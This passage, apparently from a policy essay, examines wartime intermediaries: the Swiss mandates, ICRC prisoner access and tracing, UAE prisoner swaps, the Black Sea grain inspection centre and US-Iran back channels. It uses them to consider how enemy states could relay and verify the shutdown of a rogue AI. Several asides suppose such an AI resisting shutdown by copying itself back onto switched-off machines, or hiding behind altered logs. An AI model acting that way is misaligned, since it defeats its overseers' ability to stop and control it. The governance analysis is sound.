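Russia's stated reason is harder to accept in full. Switzerland has represented Russia in Georgia since 2009, following the war between Russia and Georgia, and the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs still lists this mandate among its good offices for Russia. If the sanctions had disqualified Switzerland as an intermediary, Russia should have ended that mandate too. But Russia benefits from being represented in Georgia, whereas the new mandate would mainly have helped Ukrainians. The sanctions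 were probably both a real grievance and a convenient excuse. Only three weeks earlier, Russia had signed a grain export agreement brokered by Turkey and the United Nations, so it did not object to intermediaries in general.

### Neutral in law and neutral to the enemy

The Swiss government maintains that a neutral state may impose sanctions. The law of neutrality comes mainly from two other Hague conventions of 1907, on neutral states in land and naval wars. They forbid a neutral state to fight, to supply a belligerent with arms, or to let armies use its territory, but they do not require it to trade equally with everyone. Beyond these rules, the government regards neutrality as a policy it can adapt to circumstances. The Swiss Federal Council's *Neutrality Initiative*, a page on a popular vote in 2026, describes the sanctions as support for the international order after an attack that broke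 international law.

Switzerland did apply the military rules, even when this hurt Ukraine. In 2022 it refused to let Germany send Ukraine Swiss-made ammunition for the anti-aircraft guns Germany was supplying. The refusal angered Ukraine's supporters and did not change Russia's opinion of Switzerland.

Some Swiss thought the government had gone too far. Pro Suisse, a campaign group, and members of the right-wing Swiss People's Party launched an initiative to write a stricter neutrality into the constitution. It would have barred Switzerland from imposing sanctions on belligerents, except for those of the United Nations, but would still have allowed measures to stop others from evading sanctions through Switzerland. It would also have required the government to use the country's neutrality to mediate. Supporters could point to Russia's refusal in August 2022 as evidence that sanctions had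 already lost Switzerland a mandate.

Voters rejected the initiative on 27 September 2026, with 70.1 per cent against it overall and a majority against it in every canton, according to Le News' *Swiss voters decisively reject initiatives on neutrality and food security* (2026). Foreign Minister Ignazio Cassis said the result was "not a vote against neutrality" and that the government could still decide on sanctions case by case, according to Xinhua's *Swiss voters reject initiative to tighten constitutional neutrality* (2026).

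The vote decided what neutrality means in Switzerland, but it could not make Russia accept that definition. When a government chooses an intermediary, it uses the neutral's recent conduct towards it to judge whether the neutral will treat it fairly. Russia judged Switzerland this way, as did the Soviet Union during the Second World War and North Korea in November 2026. Each time, Switzerland had kept out of the fighting but had done something that the other government regarded as hostile.

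It is unclear whether the initiative would have won Russia over. Lifting the sanctions would have removed the stated objection, but Russia would still have had little to gain from the mandate. Other governments may also accuse a strictly neutral country of helping the aggressor. For a neutral relay for AI warnings, export controls might cause the same problem as sanctions. A country that had helped to keep advanced chips from one belligerent could be unacceptable to that belligerent even if it had an excellent legal claim to neutrality.

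### How the Red Cross works

The ICRC has had more success than the Swiss government in keeping a channel open with Russia. The ICRC (2025) reports that in mid-2025 it had daily open channels with the Russian defence ministry and regular confidential talks with the foreign ministry. Russia evidently distinguishes between the Swiss state and a private organisation in Geneva.

The ICRC's delegates can enter a prison only if the authorities allow it. They ask for much the same access as a protecting power's delegates. This includes private interviews, because prisoners are unlikely to complain in front of a guard. After a visit, they discuss what they found with the prison's management and report to the authorities in confidence.

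Confidentiality makes governments more willing to admit the delegates, since they need not fear that the findings will appear in enemy propaganda. It also means outsiders cannot learn from the ICRC how a particular prison treats its inmates. The ICRC reserves the right to speak publicly when serious violations continue and private appeals have failed, and it may publish a whole report if a government publishes only the flattering parts.

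This method would work badly for a shutdown request. Prison visits can help even if only the jailer reads the report, because the jailer can improve conditions. But if state A asked its enemy B to switch off a data centre, A would need to know whether B had done so, and a confidential report would go only to B, which would already know.

Consent has been the main obstacle in this war. In January 2023, after its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, visited Moscow, the ICRC acknowledged that it had seen only some of the prisoners and that thousands more were entitled to a visit. Access to prisoners in Russia then got worse. A spokeswoman told AFP that the ICRC had visited more than 9,800 prisoners of war on both sides by the end of August 2026, mainly in Ukraine, and that its last visit in Russia was in 2024 (*Red Cross says no access to prisoners of war in Russia*, The Straits Times, 2026).

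The Russian authorities give a more favourable account. Spoljaric was in Moscow again on 1 and 2 July 2026 to press for access, according to ICRC's *Russia* (2026). On 2 July, the state news agency RIA Novosti reported that the office of Russia's human rights ombudsman had cooperated with the ICRC in checking the conditions of more than 4,000 Ukrainian prisoners. This report and the ICRC's account could both be true if Russian officials did the checking, or if the total included visits from before 2025. The report does not show that any ICRC delegate had recently spoken to a prisoner in Russia.

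Russia has good reason to keep the delegates out if its prisons are as bad as former inmates describe. United Nations monitors interviewed released Ukrainian prisoners, and the great majority reported torture. A promise of confidentiality is less reassuring to a government with that much to hide, because the delegates would still know what they had seen.

Russia did make an exception in October 2026 for Cardinal Matteo Zuppi, an envoy of Pope Leo XIV. Murdoch (2026), in *Pope's envoy becomes first foreign representative to gain access to Ukrainian POWs*, attributes the news to Ukraine's ombudsman, Dmytro Lubinets. The claim that no foreigner had seen the prisoners since 2022 overlooks the ICRC's earlier visits. Zuppi did get in where the ICRC could not, but a single visit commits Russia to much less than the ICRC's demand to see every prisoner and make repeat visits.

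### Tracing the missing

The ICRC can do more when it does not have to enter a prison. In March 2022 it set up a bureau of about 60 specialists in Geneva to pass information between Russia and Ukraine about missing and captured people. The Third and Fourth Geneva Conventions give the ICRC's tracing agency the job of collecting such information and sending it to the other side.

According to the ICRC's explainer on the bureau (2026), each belligerent must have a national information bureau that records the enemy soldiers and civilians in its hands, dead or alive. If Russia captures a Ukrainian soldier, its bureau should send the name to Geneva. The Geneva staff pass it to the Ukrainian bureau and check whether the soldier's family has asked for news. If so, the Red Cross informs them. Staff also map who disappeared at the same time and place, because news of one soldier may help explain what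 happened to the rest of a unit.

The main figures, as of the end of July 2026, are these:

| Work of the tracing bureau and its partners | Total since 2022 |
|---|---|
| Missing people whose fate the ICRC is trying to establish | More than 266,000 |
| People about whom Russia or Ukraine has supplied information, mostly prisoners of war | Almost 23,200 |
| Families who have received news | Almost 18,000 |
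| Personal messages that the Red Cross delivered directly between prisoners and families | More than 34,300 |
| Letters that the bureau passed between the two governments | More than 41,200 |

The number of people being sought is growing much faster than the number whose families have received answers. At the end of January 2026 the ICRC (2026) was looking for 205,000 people, about 61,000 more than six months earlier. The true number of missing people is unknown because not every family contacts the Red Cross.

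The two kinds of message in the table differ in how much the ICRC knows about their delivery. Delegates collect personal messages from prisoners during visits and make sure the families get them. Letters go from one government's bureau to the other's, and the ICRC cannot confirm that anyone delivered them. In *Ukraine* (2026), the ICRC told families that it would hand their letters to the detaining authorities, and it invited only those whose relatives were confirmed prisoners to write. A neutral relay that delivered a shutdown request to a ministry could also be unable to confirm that the ministry passed it on.

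The bureau also depends on governments to report their prisoners. Stanovych (2026) reports in *Russia has kept the Red Cross away from Ukrainian POWs since 2024* that Ukrainian officials believe Russia is prosecuting about 1,500 captives whom it never confirmed as prisoners of war. One soldier's wife complained that Russia moved prisoners to another prison whenever their families located them. The ICRC can ask Russia about a name that is missing from its lists, but without visits it can do little to check the answer.

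### The explosion at Olenivka

On the night of 28 July 2022, an explosion destroyed a prison barracks at Olenivka, in the Russian-occupied part of Ukraine's Donetsk region, and killed more than 50 Ukrainian prisoners of war. Many of the inmates had surrendered that May at the Azovstal steelworks in Mariupol. Russia blamed a Ukrainian strike with American-made HIMARS rockets. Ukraine accused Russia of killing the prisoners and blaming Ukraine to cover it up, which would make the explosion a false flag, an attack staged to look like someone else's.

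Both governments asked for an international investigation. UN Secretary-General António Guterres announced a fact-finding mission within a week, but its members never reached the site, and Guterres disbanded it in January 2023 because they had no guarantee of safe access. Russia gave up nothing by asking for an investigation, but allowing one would have meant opening the prison to people who might contradict its account.

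The UN human rights office investigated from a distance instead, using interviews with survivors and other evidence. In July 2023 it concluded that HIMARS rockets had not caused the explosion. This undermined the Russian account, but without examining the site and the remains, independent investigators could not fully establish what had happened. A few weeks after the explosion, Russia did admit inspectors from the UN's nuclear agency to the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant.

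A dispute about a rogue AI could easily resemble the one over Olenivka. Each side might blame the other for the damage and call for an inquiry, while the side that controlled the machines kept investigators away from them. Delay would make this worse, since logs are easier to alter than a burnt building.

Ukraine directed some of its anger at the ICRC. After the explosion, President Volodymyr Zelensky said the ICRC and the United Nations had guaranteed the lives of the soldiers who left Azovstal. The ICRC replied that it had registered prisoners as they came out but had never guaranteed their safety in enemy hands, because it could not. Such a misunderstanding is serious for any intermediary. In 1981 Algeria controlled Iran's money and had written terms for releasing it, whereas the ICRC had a list of names and no way to make Russia protect the people on it.

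That October Zelensky complained more sharply, accusing the ICRC of not doing enough to reach the prison. Lubinets also urged Spoljaric, the ICRC's new president, to arrange a visit (Ukrinform, *Lubinets meets with new ICRC president, notes importance of visit to Olenivka*). On 14 October the ICRC replied publicly that it was ready to go but could not enter "by force" a place that would not admit it, The Kyiv Independent reported. The ICRC added that denying it access to thousands of prisoners breached the Geneva Conventions.

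The ICRC was right about the limits of its power. Its critics have a better case that it should have complained publicly sooner, since by October the war was nearly eight months old. But there is little sign that publicity would have gained it access to the prison. The ICRC has now tried private talks, public statements and visits by its president, and Russia has still not let ICRC delegates back in.

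### Exchanges through the Emirates

Efforts to free prisoners have been more successful than efforts to gain access for inspectors. On 23 October 2026, Russia and Ukraine each released 270 captives in an exchange that the United Arab Emirates helped to arrange. It was the 27th such exchange and brought the total to 8,537 people from both sides, according to The National's *Russia and Ukraine exchange 540 captives after latest UAE mediation* (2026).

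These totals come from the Emirati government, which is keen to publicise them. But The Moscow Times' *Russia and Ukraine Release 160 POWs Each* (2026) reports that Russia's defence ministry also credited the Emirates with mediating an exchange of 160 prisoners from each side in June. It is less clear what Emirati diplomats do. Their government calls the work mediation, but its announcements consist mostly of numbers and thanks, so the Emirates may be providing good offices in the narrower sense. Russia and Ukraine can also reach agreement without them, as they did at direct talks in Istanbul in May 2025, when they agreed to release 1,000 prisoners each.

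The Emirates has no mandate under either the Vienna or the Geneva Conventions, and it probably does not need one. A protecting power must get permission to operate, often for years, in a hostile country. The Emirates only needs both governments to answer its messages, and either can stop at any time.

The Emirati foreign ministry attributes the success of its mediation to its "distinguished relations" with both countries, according to Emirates 24/7's *New UAE mediation between Russia and Ukraine succeeds in releasing 370 prisoners* (2026). This is self-flattering but plausible, because neither side had much reason to regard the Emirates as an enemy. The country did not join the Western sanctions, and it remained an important place for Russians to do business. In February 2022 it abstained when the UN Security Council voted on a resolution deploring the invasion, but a few days later it supported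 a similar resolution in the General Assembly.

Good relations are only part of the explanation, because the exchanges are also unusually easy to agree on. Each government wants its own soldiers back and can count them as they arrive. The Emirati exchanges have averaged about 316 people, so neither side risks very much at once. If one side cheated, the other could refuse the next exchange. This gives both some of the protection against cheating that Algeria's escrow account provided in the single exchange of 1981.

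A shutdown would be hard to divide up in the same way. If two enemies each switched off a few machines at a time, checked the results and continued, a rogue AI might copy itself back onto the first machines before the last ones were off.

The talks in Abu Dhabi in November 2026 showed the limits of this cooperation. Russia and Ukraine agreed in principle to exchange 1,000 prisoners each, but Russian negotiators claimed they had no mandate even to discuss ending strikes on Ukraine's power grid (Dixon and Beznosiuk, 2026, *The current approach to peace talks won't end Russia's war in 2027*). CIA Director John Ratcliffe expects President Vladimir Putin to consider diplomacy only if Russia's winter offensive fails (Culverwell, 2026, *Putin could turn to diplomacy if Russia's winter offensive fails*).

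An equal exchange of prisoners leaves the military balance roughly unchanged, but if Russia had ended the strikes, it would have lost a way to put pressure on Ukraine. A government that switched off a data centre its army relies on would also give up a military advantage, and a friendly go-between might not be enough to persuade it to do so.

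## The joint inspection centre of the Black Sea Grain Initiative, 2022–2023

Russian and Ukrainian inspectors began searching cargo ships together near Istanbul in the same month that Russia refused to deal with Switzerland. They worked for the Joint Coordination Centre, which ran the Black Sea Grain Initiative. This agreement of 22 July 2022 let ships carry grain out of three Ukrainian ports. Turkey hosted the centre, and the United Nations supplied its secretariat.

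The Russian navy had closed Ukraine's ports at the start of the invasion. Ukraine had been supplying around 15 per cent of the world's corn exports and 10 per cent of its wheat exports, so food prices jumped. According to *The Black Sea Grain Deal* (Soldatenko, 2023), a deal became possible after Ukraine sank Russia's flagship, the *Moskva*, and retook Snake Island, beside the main shipping route. The Russian fleet then kept its distance, so Ukraine had less reason to fear a landing if it opened its ports.

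### Two copies of one agreement

Ukraine refused to sign anything with Russia. According to Ukrinform's *Ukraine does not sign any documents with Russia in Istanbul*, Mykhailo Podolyak, an adviser in the president's office, said that Ukraine would take on obligations only to Turkey and the UN, while Russia signed a "mirror agreement" with the same two. UN Secretary-General António Guterres signed both copies as a witness. The negotiators also bargained over the port names. They spelled Odesa the Ukrainian way and Chernomorsk the Russian way, and called the third port by an old name, Yuzhny, that both languages spell alike.

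Algeria had solved a similar problem in 1981 by issuing its own declaration. Russia and Ukraine came closer to a direct agreement than Podolyak suggested. The United Nations' *Initiative on the Safe Transportation of Grain and Foodstuffs from Ukrainian Ports* lists Turkey, Russia and Ukraine, but not the UN itself, as the parties, and records that they "agree as follows".

Lawyers disagree about whether the agreement was a treaty. Just Security's *The Law of Treaties in Wartime* argues that it was, partly because of words such as "Parties" and "shall". Soldatenko points out that the promise not to attack ships uses the softer "will", and suspects that both governments wanted to be able to leave easily. They could in any case, because the agreement ran for 120 days at a time and renewed automatically unless a party gave notice to end or change it.

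On the same day, Russia signed a separate three-year memorandum with the UN Secretariat, in which the Secretariat promised to "continue efforts" to help Russian food and fertiliser reach world markets. Western sanctions mostly exempted these goods, but many banks, insurers and shipping companies still avoided Russian customers. The grain agreement did not mention the memorandum, but Russia treated the two as a single deal, which later caused a lot of trouble.

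### A ship's voyage to Odesa and back

Under the Joint Coordination Centre's *Procedures for Merchant Vessels*, an empty bulk carrier heading for Odesa to load wheat had to send the Ukrainian port authorities a form at least 44 hours before it reached the anchorage near Istanbul. The form gave the ship's identification numbers, the names and nationalities of the crew, and the captain's satellite phone number. The Ukrainians then submitted the ship to the centre, where the delegations had to agree to register it.

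At the anchorage, a team of Russian, Ukrainian, Turkish and UN inspectors boarded the ship. The captain had the cargo hatches open and the crew list and tank records ready. This first inspection was simple because the agreement covered only exports, so any cargo on an inbound ship was a violation. The team reported the ship as cleared or not cleared, and the centre reviewed the report and told the captain whether to proceed.

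The ship then sails north through a corridor that was originally 111 nautical miles long and three wide. It must plan to pass through between 5 a.m. and 9 p.m., to avoid floating mines and being misidentified. No military vessel, aircraft or drone may come within ten nautical miles of it on the high seas. Beforehand, the centre tells each delegation the ship's movements, and each delegation informs its own armed forces and confirms that units in the area know.

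On the way back the ship stops near Istanbul for a second inspection. This time the holds may contain only grain, other approved food, or fertiliser. If the team is satisfied, the ship goes on to its destination.

Searching ships off Istanbul avoided the access problem that had defeated the neutral inspectors in Korea. Podolyak had ruled out any Russian presence in Ukrainian ports, and this arrangement required none. Russian and Ukrainian inspectors also searched the same holds together, so neither side had to trust a neutral's report. It helped that the ships could sail to the inspectors. Inspectors would have to travel to a data centre, though a belligerent might be willing to send a few seized machines to a third country.

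The centre also dealt with hazards, though slowly. On 25 October 2022 a ship in the corridor reported something that looked like a mine. The next day the centre sent a tug and a rescue boat from Odesa to search. They found no mine, according to Interfax's *No mines found in Black Sea Grain Initiative's humanitarian corridor* (2022), but the centre ordered a tug escort as a precaution. No loaded ship left port during the search, so the false alarm held up a day's traffic even though all four delegations were cooperating at the time.

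### How much it moved

By 15 June 2023 the centre had handled 1,940 voyages and 31.9 million tonnes of food, according to an update from the United Nations (2023), which also gives these monthly figures:

| Month | Inspections per day | Exports (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | 4.1 | 1.57 |
| September | 10.4 | 3.91 |
| October | 10.6 | 4.24 |
| November | 7.3 | 2.61 |
| December | 6.5 | 3.74 |
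| January 2023 | 5.6 | 3.02 |
| February | 5.3 | 3.39 |
| March | 5.6 | 3.93 |
| April | 4.0 | 2.79 |
| May | 3.1 | 1.33 |
| 1–15 June | 1.7 | 1.36 |

The total passed 32 million tonnes by the end of the initiative, according to DevelopmentAid's *One year of the Black Sea Initiative*, a reprint of a UN article.

Even in the best months, inspectors could not keep up. The United Nations (2022) reported that about 120 ships were waiting in early October, and that a loaded ship spent an average of nine days off Istanbul before anyone searched it. Shipowners caused some of the delay. Inspectors had to break off more than 50 times because a ship was not ready, for example because its papers were out of date.

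### Sevastopol, 29 October 2022

Early on 29 October, drones attacked Russian warships at Sevastopol, the main base of Russia's Black Sea Fleet, in occupied Crimea. Russia blamed Ukraine, said it could no longer guarantee the safety of grain ships, and suspended its participation in the initiative indefinitely.

At a meeting of the centre the next day, the Russian delegation offered to keep talking to the UN and Turkey and to help remotely with urgent decisions, according to a UN note. No ship used the corridor that day, and 97 loaded ships were waiting for inspection around Istanbul. The other three delegations agreed to carry on. They planned sixteen sailings for 31 October and told the Russians about each one so that the Russian navy would know where the ships were.

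Russia made its most serious accusation at the UN Security Council on 31 October. Its ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, said that coordinates recovered from one drone put its starting point in the corridor's security area. According to the UN's summary of the meeting, *Russian Federation's Suspension of Participation in Black Sea Grain Initiative*, he said this "could mean" that someone had launched the drone from a civilian ship chartered by Ukraine or its Western backers. In that case, Ukraine would have used a humanitarian scheme as cover for an attack.

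Martin Griffiths, the UN's humanitarian chief, replied that none of the initiative's ships had been in the corridor on the night of the attack or had reported an incident that weekend. Nine ships passed through the corridor on 29 October, according to a UN note issued that day. This is consistent with Griffiths's statement because ships sailed in daylight. iNFOnews quoted him as saying that the corridor "is not open at 4 a.m."

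The reply was strong because the centre had been tracking ships for three months, and Russia had received the same information as everyone else. But the records had gaps. Captains reported their positions only every two hours, and ships' automatic signals were unreliable in that part of the Black Sea. The UN later counted interruptions on more than 400 voyages. The centre also had no records of ships outside the initiative. Its evidence made Nebenzia's suggestion unlikely, but it could not show where the drones had come from.

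The two sides also read the rules differently. Griffiths called the corridor "just lines on a chart", with no special status when it was empty. The centre's procedures support this, since they set the buffer around the ship. But the agreement bars military craft from approaching the corridor without permission, whether or not a ship is there, so Russia could argue that a drone crossing the empty corridor violated it. Soldatenko wrote in April 2023 that it was still unclear whether any drone had done so. Kenya had asked the Security Council for a UN fact-finding mission, and Griffiths wanted the centre's own experts to look into Russia's complaint.

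### How Turkey brought Russia back

Inspections sped up without Russia. UN and Turkish teams searched 46 ships on 31 October, according to S&P Global (2022), and 36 the next day, more than three times the usual rate. They had planned to use ten teams instead of the usual four or five, and fewer delegations had to agree on each ship.

After Russia suspended its participation, traffic through the corridor fell from twelve loaded ships on 31 October 2022 to three on 1 November, and the centre planned none for 2 November. Industry sources told Kucukgocmen and Landay (2022), in *Russia says it resumes participation in Ukraine grain deal*, that insurers had stopped issuing new contracts because of the suspension. Russia could therefore stop most of the traffic without directly threatening any ship.

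The agreement had no procedure for settling disputes, so Turkey and the UN had to find a solution. On 1 November Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, telephoned President Putin, and the two countries' defence ministers spoke. Turkish officials also contacted Ukraine. The next day Erdoğan announced that the shipments would resume at noon.

Russia's defence ministry said that Ukraine had given written guarantees not to use the corridor or the ports for military operations. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian Defence Ministry announces resumption of grain deal* (2022) reproduces the one sentence the ministry quoted from them, in which Ukraine promised to use the corridor only in accordance with the initiative and the centre's rules. Ukraine had already agreed to that in July. On 3 November its foreign ministry said Ukraine had made no new commitments, RFE/RL reported. Both governments could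 have been telling the truth, because Russia could call the written text a guarantee even though it committed Ukraine to nothing new.

This was probably a way for Russia to save face, but it does not explain why Russia wanted to return. A senior Ukrainian official attributed the return mainly to Turkish pressure, according to SBS's *Russia has rejoined a deal to ship vital Ukraine grain exports* (2022). Putin's remarks are consistent with this explanation. He reserved the right to leave again, but promised that even then Russia would not hinder grain shipments to Turkey, and he praised Turkey's neutrality.

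That praise is odd given how Russia treated Switzerland. Turkey belongs to NATO, and a Turkish company had sold Ukraine armed drones, while Switzerland had withheld even ammunition. But Turkey had not joined the sanctions against Russia, it controlled the only way out of the Black Sea, and Russia needed its trade. Russia seems to have cared less about strict neutrality than about what it could lose by offending the intermediary.

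### The slowdown and Russia's exit

Inspections never returned to their October 2022 level. Inspectors searched about half as many ships a day in March 2023 as in October, but exports were only 7 per cent lower, probably because owners were sending larger ships. Exports then fell further. The average inspection lengthened from 2 hours 32 minutes in March to 3 hours 27 minutes in May. In late May the centre went from three teams to two, and it inspected no ships in the first four days of June because the parties could not agree on which ones to search.

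Because the delegations had to agree, any one of them could block new ships on any day. On eight days in the first half of June, at least one delegation did so. The UN's update does not identify which, but Russia had the clearest motive. Soldatenko suggests that Russian inspectors may have worked slowly to extract concessions. Russia wanted Western countries to resume supplying farm machinery and to reconnect its state agricultural bank to SWIFT, the network that banks use for payment messages. It also wanted to restart a pipeline carrying Russian ammonia to Yuzhny. That port had handled more than a third of the initiative's exports, but in mid-June no ship was loading there.

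Renewals gave Russia another opportunity to exert pressure. In March 2023 it agreed to only 60 more days, while Ukraine insisted that the extension was for 120. Neither Turkey nor the UN said publicly who was right. Ukraine could not safely push its claim, because Russia's request for a change was enough to prevent automatic renewal, and a formal dispute might have ended the initiative immediately.

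Russia let the agreement lapse on 17 July 2023. It then reportedly attacked food export facilities in the ports several times, according to Just Security's *What You Need to Know*.

### What an inspector could not find in a hold

The centre was good at checking cargo and crews. Russia mainly worried that ships might bring weapons into Ukraine, and its own inspectors could look for them. Nebenzia still complained to the Security Council about possible smuggling, citing discussions on Ukrainian social media, but did not report that inspectors had found any weapons.

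The UN could time inspections to the minute and show that they were getting longer, but it was harder to tell whether an inspector was being careful or obstructive. If enemies ever inspected each other's computers for a rogue AI, it would be just as hard to judge why an engineer wanted another day with the logs, and a day's delay might matter far more than it does for a cargo of wheat.

The centre also could not tell whether Ukraine would keep its word about the corridor. Soldatenko found no reports of naval drones attacking the Russian fleet in Crimea from November until 22 March, a few days after Russia refused the longer extension. Ukraine may have paused the attacks to protect the grain trade or for military reasons.

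The memorandum on Russian exports was the hardest commitment to check, and the centre had no authority over it. The UN had promised only to try to help those exports, and the results depended on private banks and insurers it could not command. Russia could always say that the UN had not tried hard enough, and no inspection could prove otherwise. The memorandum also made the UN's position awkward, since it was supposed to be impartial at the centre while it was committed to helping Russia elsewhere.

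A warring state might similarly agree to a shutdown only in return for something unrelated, such as an end to restrictions on the chips it could buy. Inspectors could confirm that its machines were off, but if the chips never came, the state could switch the machines back on.

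## Iran and the United States since 2020: Switzerland, Oman, Qatar and Pakistan

Switzerland has represented American interests in Tehran since 1980, and for decades the two governments usually sent each other confidential notes through the Swiss. By the time the two countries went to war in 2026, several other governments were carrying messages as well, and some of them came under attack.

### The fax of January 2020

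Shortly before one in the morning on 3 January 2020, American drones killed General Qassem Soleimani at Baghdad airport. Soleimani commanded the Quds Force, the branch of Iran's Revolutionary Guards that operates abroad. As soon as Washington had confirmed his death, it sent Iran a note through the Swiss. *Swiss Back Channel Helped Defuse U.S.-Iran Crisis* (Hinshaw, Parkinson and Faucon, 2020) reports that the note arrived on an encrypted fax machine in a sealed room at the Swiss embassy in Tehran. The machine belongs to a Swiss government network that also connects the foreign ministry in Bern and the embassy in Washington, and only the most senior officials have the key cards to use it. Ambassador Markus Leitner delivered the note by hand to Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, early that morning.

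The note urged Iran not to escalate. Zarif responded by calling the US Secretary of State, Mike Pompeo, "a bully". Accounts differ on when Iran sent a proper answer. Baker, Bergman and colleagues (2020) write in *How Trump Pushed U.S. and Iran to the Brink of War* that Leitner went back for Iran's response at the end of the same day. Hinshaw and colleagues date a more restrained message to 5 January. Both may be right, since notes went back and forth for days.

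Officials also disagree about what the first note said. A deputy commander of the Revolutionary Guards told Iranian television that the Americans had asked Iran to keep its revenge proportionate, but American officials denied this. Switzerland could presumably settle the question by publishing the note, but few governments would then trust it to carry their messages.

On the evening of 7 January, Washington time, Iran fired 16 missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops. A unit of the US National Security Agency had already worked out from images and intercepted communications that an attack was coming. The barrage lasted about an hour. Iran then told the Swiss that its retaliation was over. According to Baker and colleagues, the message reached Brian Hook, the American special representative for Iran, two minutes after the Iranians handed it over, and President Donald Trump saw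 it within five. By comparison, the Allied reply to Japan in August 1945 took nineteen hours to travel from Washington to Tokyo through the Swiss.

The Americans could see that the missiles had stopped, but they could not tell whether Iran meant to fire more. Baker and colleagues credit the Swiss message with persuading Trump to stand down. Early reports of no casualties also helped, although the US military later diagnosed more than 100 soldiers with brain injuries.

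The delivery took only two minutes partly because Trump's advisers had already gathered at the White House, the message was short, and Iran was asking them only not to act. The American note of 3 January had taken longer because an ambassador had to carry it to a minister. The exchange between leaders did not calm Iran's air defence crews, who shot down a Ukrainian airliner a few hours after the missile attack, killing 176 people.

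*US government uses Swiss diplomatic network to communicate with Iran* (2020) explains that two states must use the same algorithms for a direct encrypted link, and neither likes to share its ciphers with an enemy. A Swiss link lets them keep their ciphers to themselves, but both must trust Swiss machines. The article adds that the CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought the Swiss cipher-machine maker Crypto AG in 1970, and that the CIA remained an owner until 2018. The Swiss government reportedly always received secure versions, but a second Swiss manufacturer, Omnisec, sold weakened devices even to Swiss federal agencies. Such a weakness would do little harm to a note that was going to Washington anyway, but it could have let the Americans read what Swiss diplomats told Bern about Iran.

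Iran later sent its own warning through the Swiss. After Israel bombed an Iranian diplomatic compound in Syria in April 2024, Iran summoned the Swiss chargé d'affaires at midnight. According to the Stimson Center, Iran wanted the United States to know that a response was imminent and that American forces should stay out of it.

### Qatar, target and mediator in one day

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and Iran called in the Swiss ambassador within hours, the Tages-Anzeiger (2025) reported. A week later Switzerland closed its embassy in Tehran because of the danger. Qatar then helped to arrange a ceasefire. The ambassador later returned by land through Azerbaijan, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss embassy in Tehran re-opens*.

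The United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June. The next day, just before 1 p.m. in Washington, Iran fired 14 missiles at Al Udeid, the American air base in Qatar. They injured nobody, and Trump publicly thanked Iran for "early notice", as Michigan Public (2025) reported.

It is unclear how Iran gave this notice. Oman Observer's *Iran informed Qatar in advance of strikes on US bases* (2025) cites a source who told Reuters that Iran had coordinated the attack beforehand, which led Qatar to close its airspace. But Egypt Independent reports that a Qatari spokesman told CNN that Qatar had received intelligence from Washington and no direct warning from Iran. Iran may have warned the Americans another way. Qatar also had a reason to deny involvement, since admitting that it had helped arrange an attack on its own territory would have been embarrassing. The Americans did not rely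 on the warning alone. Dozens of their aircraft had disappeared from Al Udeid the week before, according to satellite images described in Prothom Alo's *How Iran's 'telegraphed' strikes on Qatari soil paved way to Israel truce*.

About five hours after the missiles, Trump announced a ceasefire between Israel and Iran. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) describes it as an American proposal that Qatar mediated, and Al-Monitor's *Trump announces Iran-Israel ceasefire as IRGC targets Qatar's Al-Udeid* (2025) reports that a US official confirmed Qatar's role. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, then said there was no agreement, but that Iran would stop firing if Israel stopped by 4 a.m. Tehran time. Both sides kept firing into the morning before the ceasefire took hold, and it lasted eight months.

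### An attack during negotiations

Oman had more experience as an intermediary than Qatar. The Iran Primer notes Oman's long history as a back channel, and the Omani foreign minister had mediated nuclear talks between the United States and Iran from April 2025. By early 2026 Washington and Tehran also had a direct line. At one point that winter, Trump's advisers were sure he would order a strike on Iran. According to Ynetnews' *Advisers were certain Trump would approve an Iran strike*, Araghchi persuaded him to wait with a text message, passed on by Trump's envoy Steve Witkoff, saying that Iran had halted the executions of about 800 people.

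The Americans negotiated and prepared for war at the same time. Axios' *Two months, two tracks* (2026) describes "deliberate disinformation" and argues that uncertainty about Trump's intentions left Iran's leaders exposed. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked, killing the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many other officials. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, at American bases and at neighbouring states, and closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which ships carry oil out of the Persian Gulf.

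Surprise probably helped the attackers, but it made later American offers harder to believe. In April an Iranian hardliner, Hossein Shariatmadari, argued that Washington would use any ceasefire to prepare its next attack.

### The Swiss embassy closes again

The Swiss channel stayed open when the war began. On 2 March the Swiss foreign ministry told Reuters (2026) that the channel had been active since the first day of the war and "operates in both directions". Four Swiss employees left Iran the next day. At the end of that week, six Swiss and 18 local staff were still working at the embassy under constant bombing, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss embassy in Tehran remains open*.

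On 11 March, the Swiss foreign ministry announced that it had temporarily closed the embassy because it could no longer guarantee the staff's safety (FDFA, 2026). Ambassador Olivier Bangerter and the other five Swiss left by land. The ministry said it would maintain communication between the Iranian and US governments, since it could exercise the mandate "independently of geographical location".

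A technical team of four returned in the week of 24 April, according to the Swiss government's *Swiss embassy in Tehran to gradually reopen* (2026). The team could not yet offer consular services. The government said the channel had worked throughout the closure but did not explain how. For six weeks, no Swiss diplomat could have taken a note to the Iranian foreign ministry in person, as Leitner did in 2020. Swiss officials may have passed messages through Iranian diplomats in other countries or by telephone. The government also did not disclose how many messages it carried, so its work is hard to compare with Pakistan's.

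### Pakistan and the April ceasefire

Pakistan became the main intermediary while the Swiss embassy was closed. It borders Iran, had good relations with both governments and already represented Iranian interests in Washington. On 25 March its officials delivered a 15-point American proposal to Iran. Iran rejected it and replied with five conditions. On 5 April Pakistan went beyond good offices to mediation by proposing its own plan for a 45-day truce in two phases, and Iran answered with ten points.

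*Mediators worked through threats and strikes to broker the U.S.-Iran deal* (Ahmed, Sewell and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Pakistani team relayed messages over a secure system. A Pakistani official said staff had been warned that they could go to prison for life for leaking. Pakistan's army chief, Field Marshal Asim Munir, also had a direct line to Trump.

The ceasefire came together in a single day, which Pager, Rogers and Fassihi reconstruct in *Inside the White House scramble for a ceasefire deal with Iran* from interviews with people in three countries. On the morning of 7 April, Trump threatened to wipe out "a whole civilization" unless Iran reopened the strait by 8 p.m. Iran received the threat publicly and, through Pakistan, privately. Iranian leaders then told Pakistan that they would stop exchanging messages with Washington.

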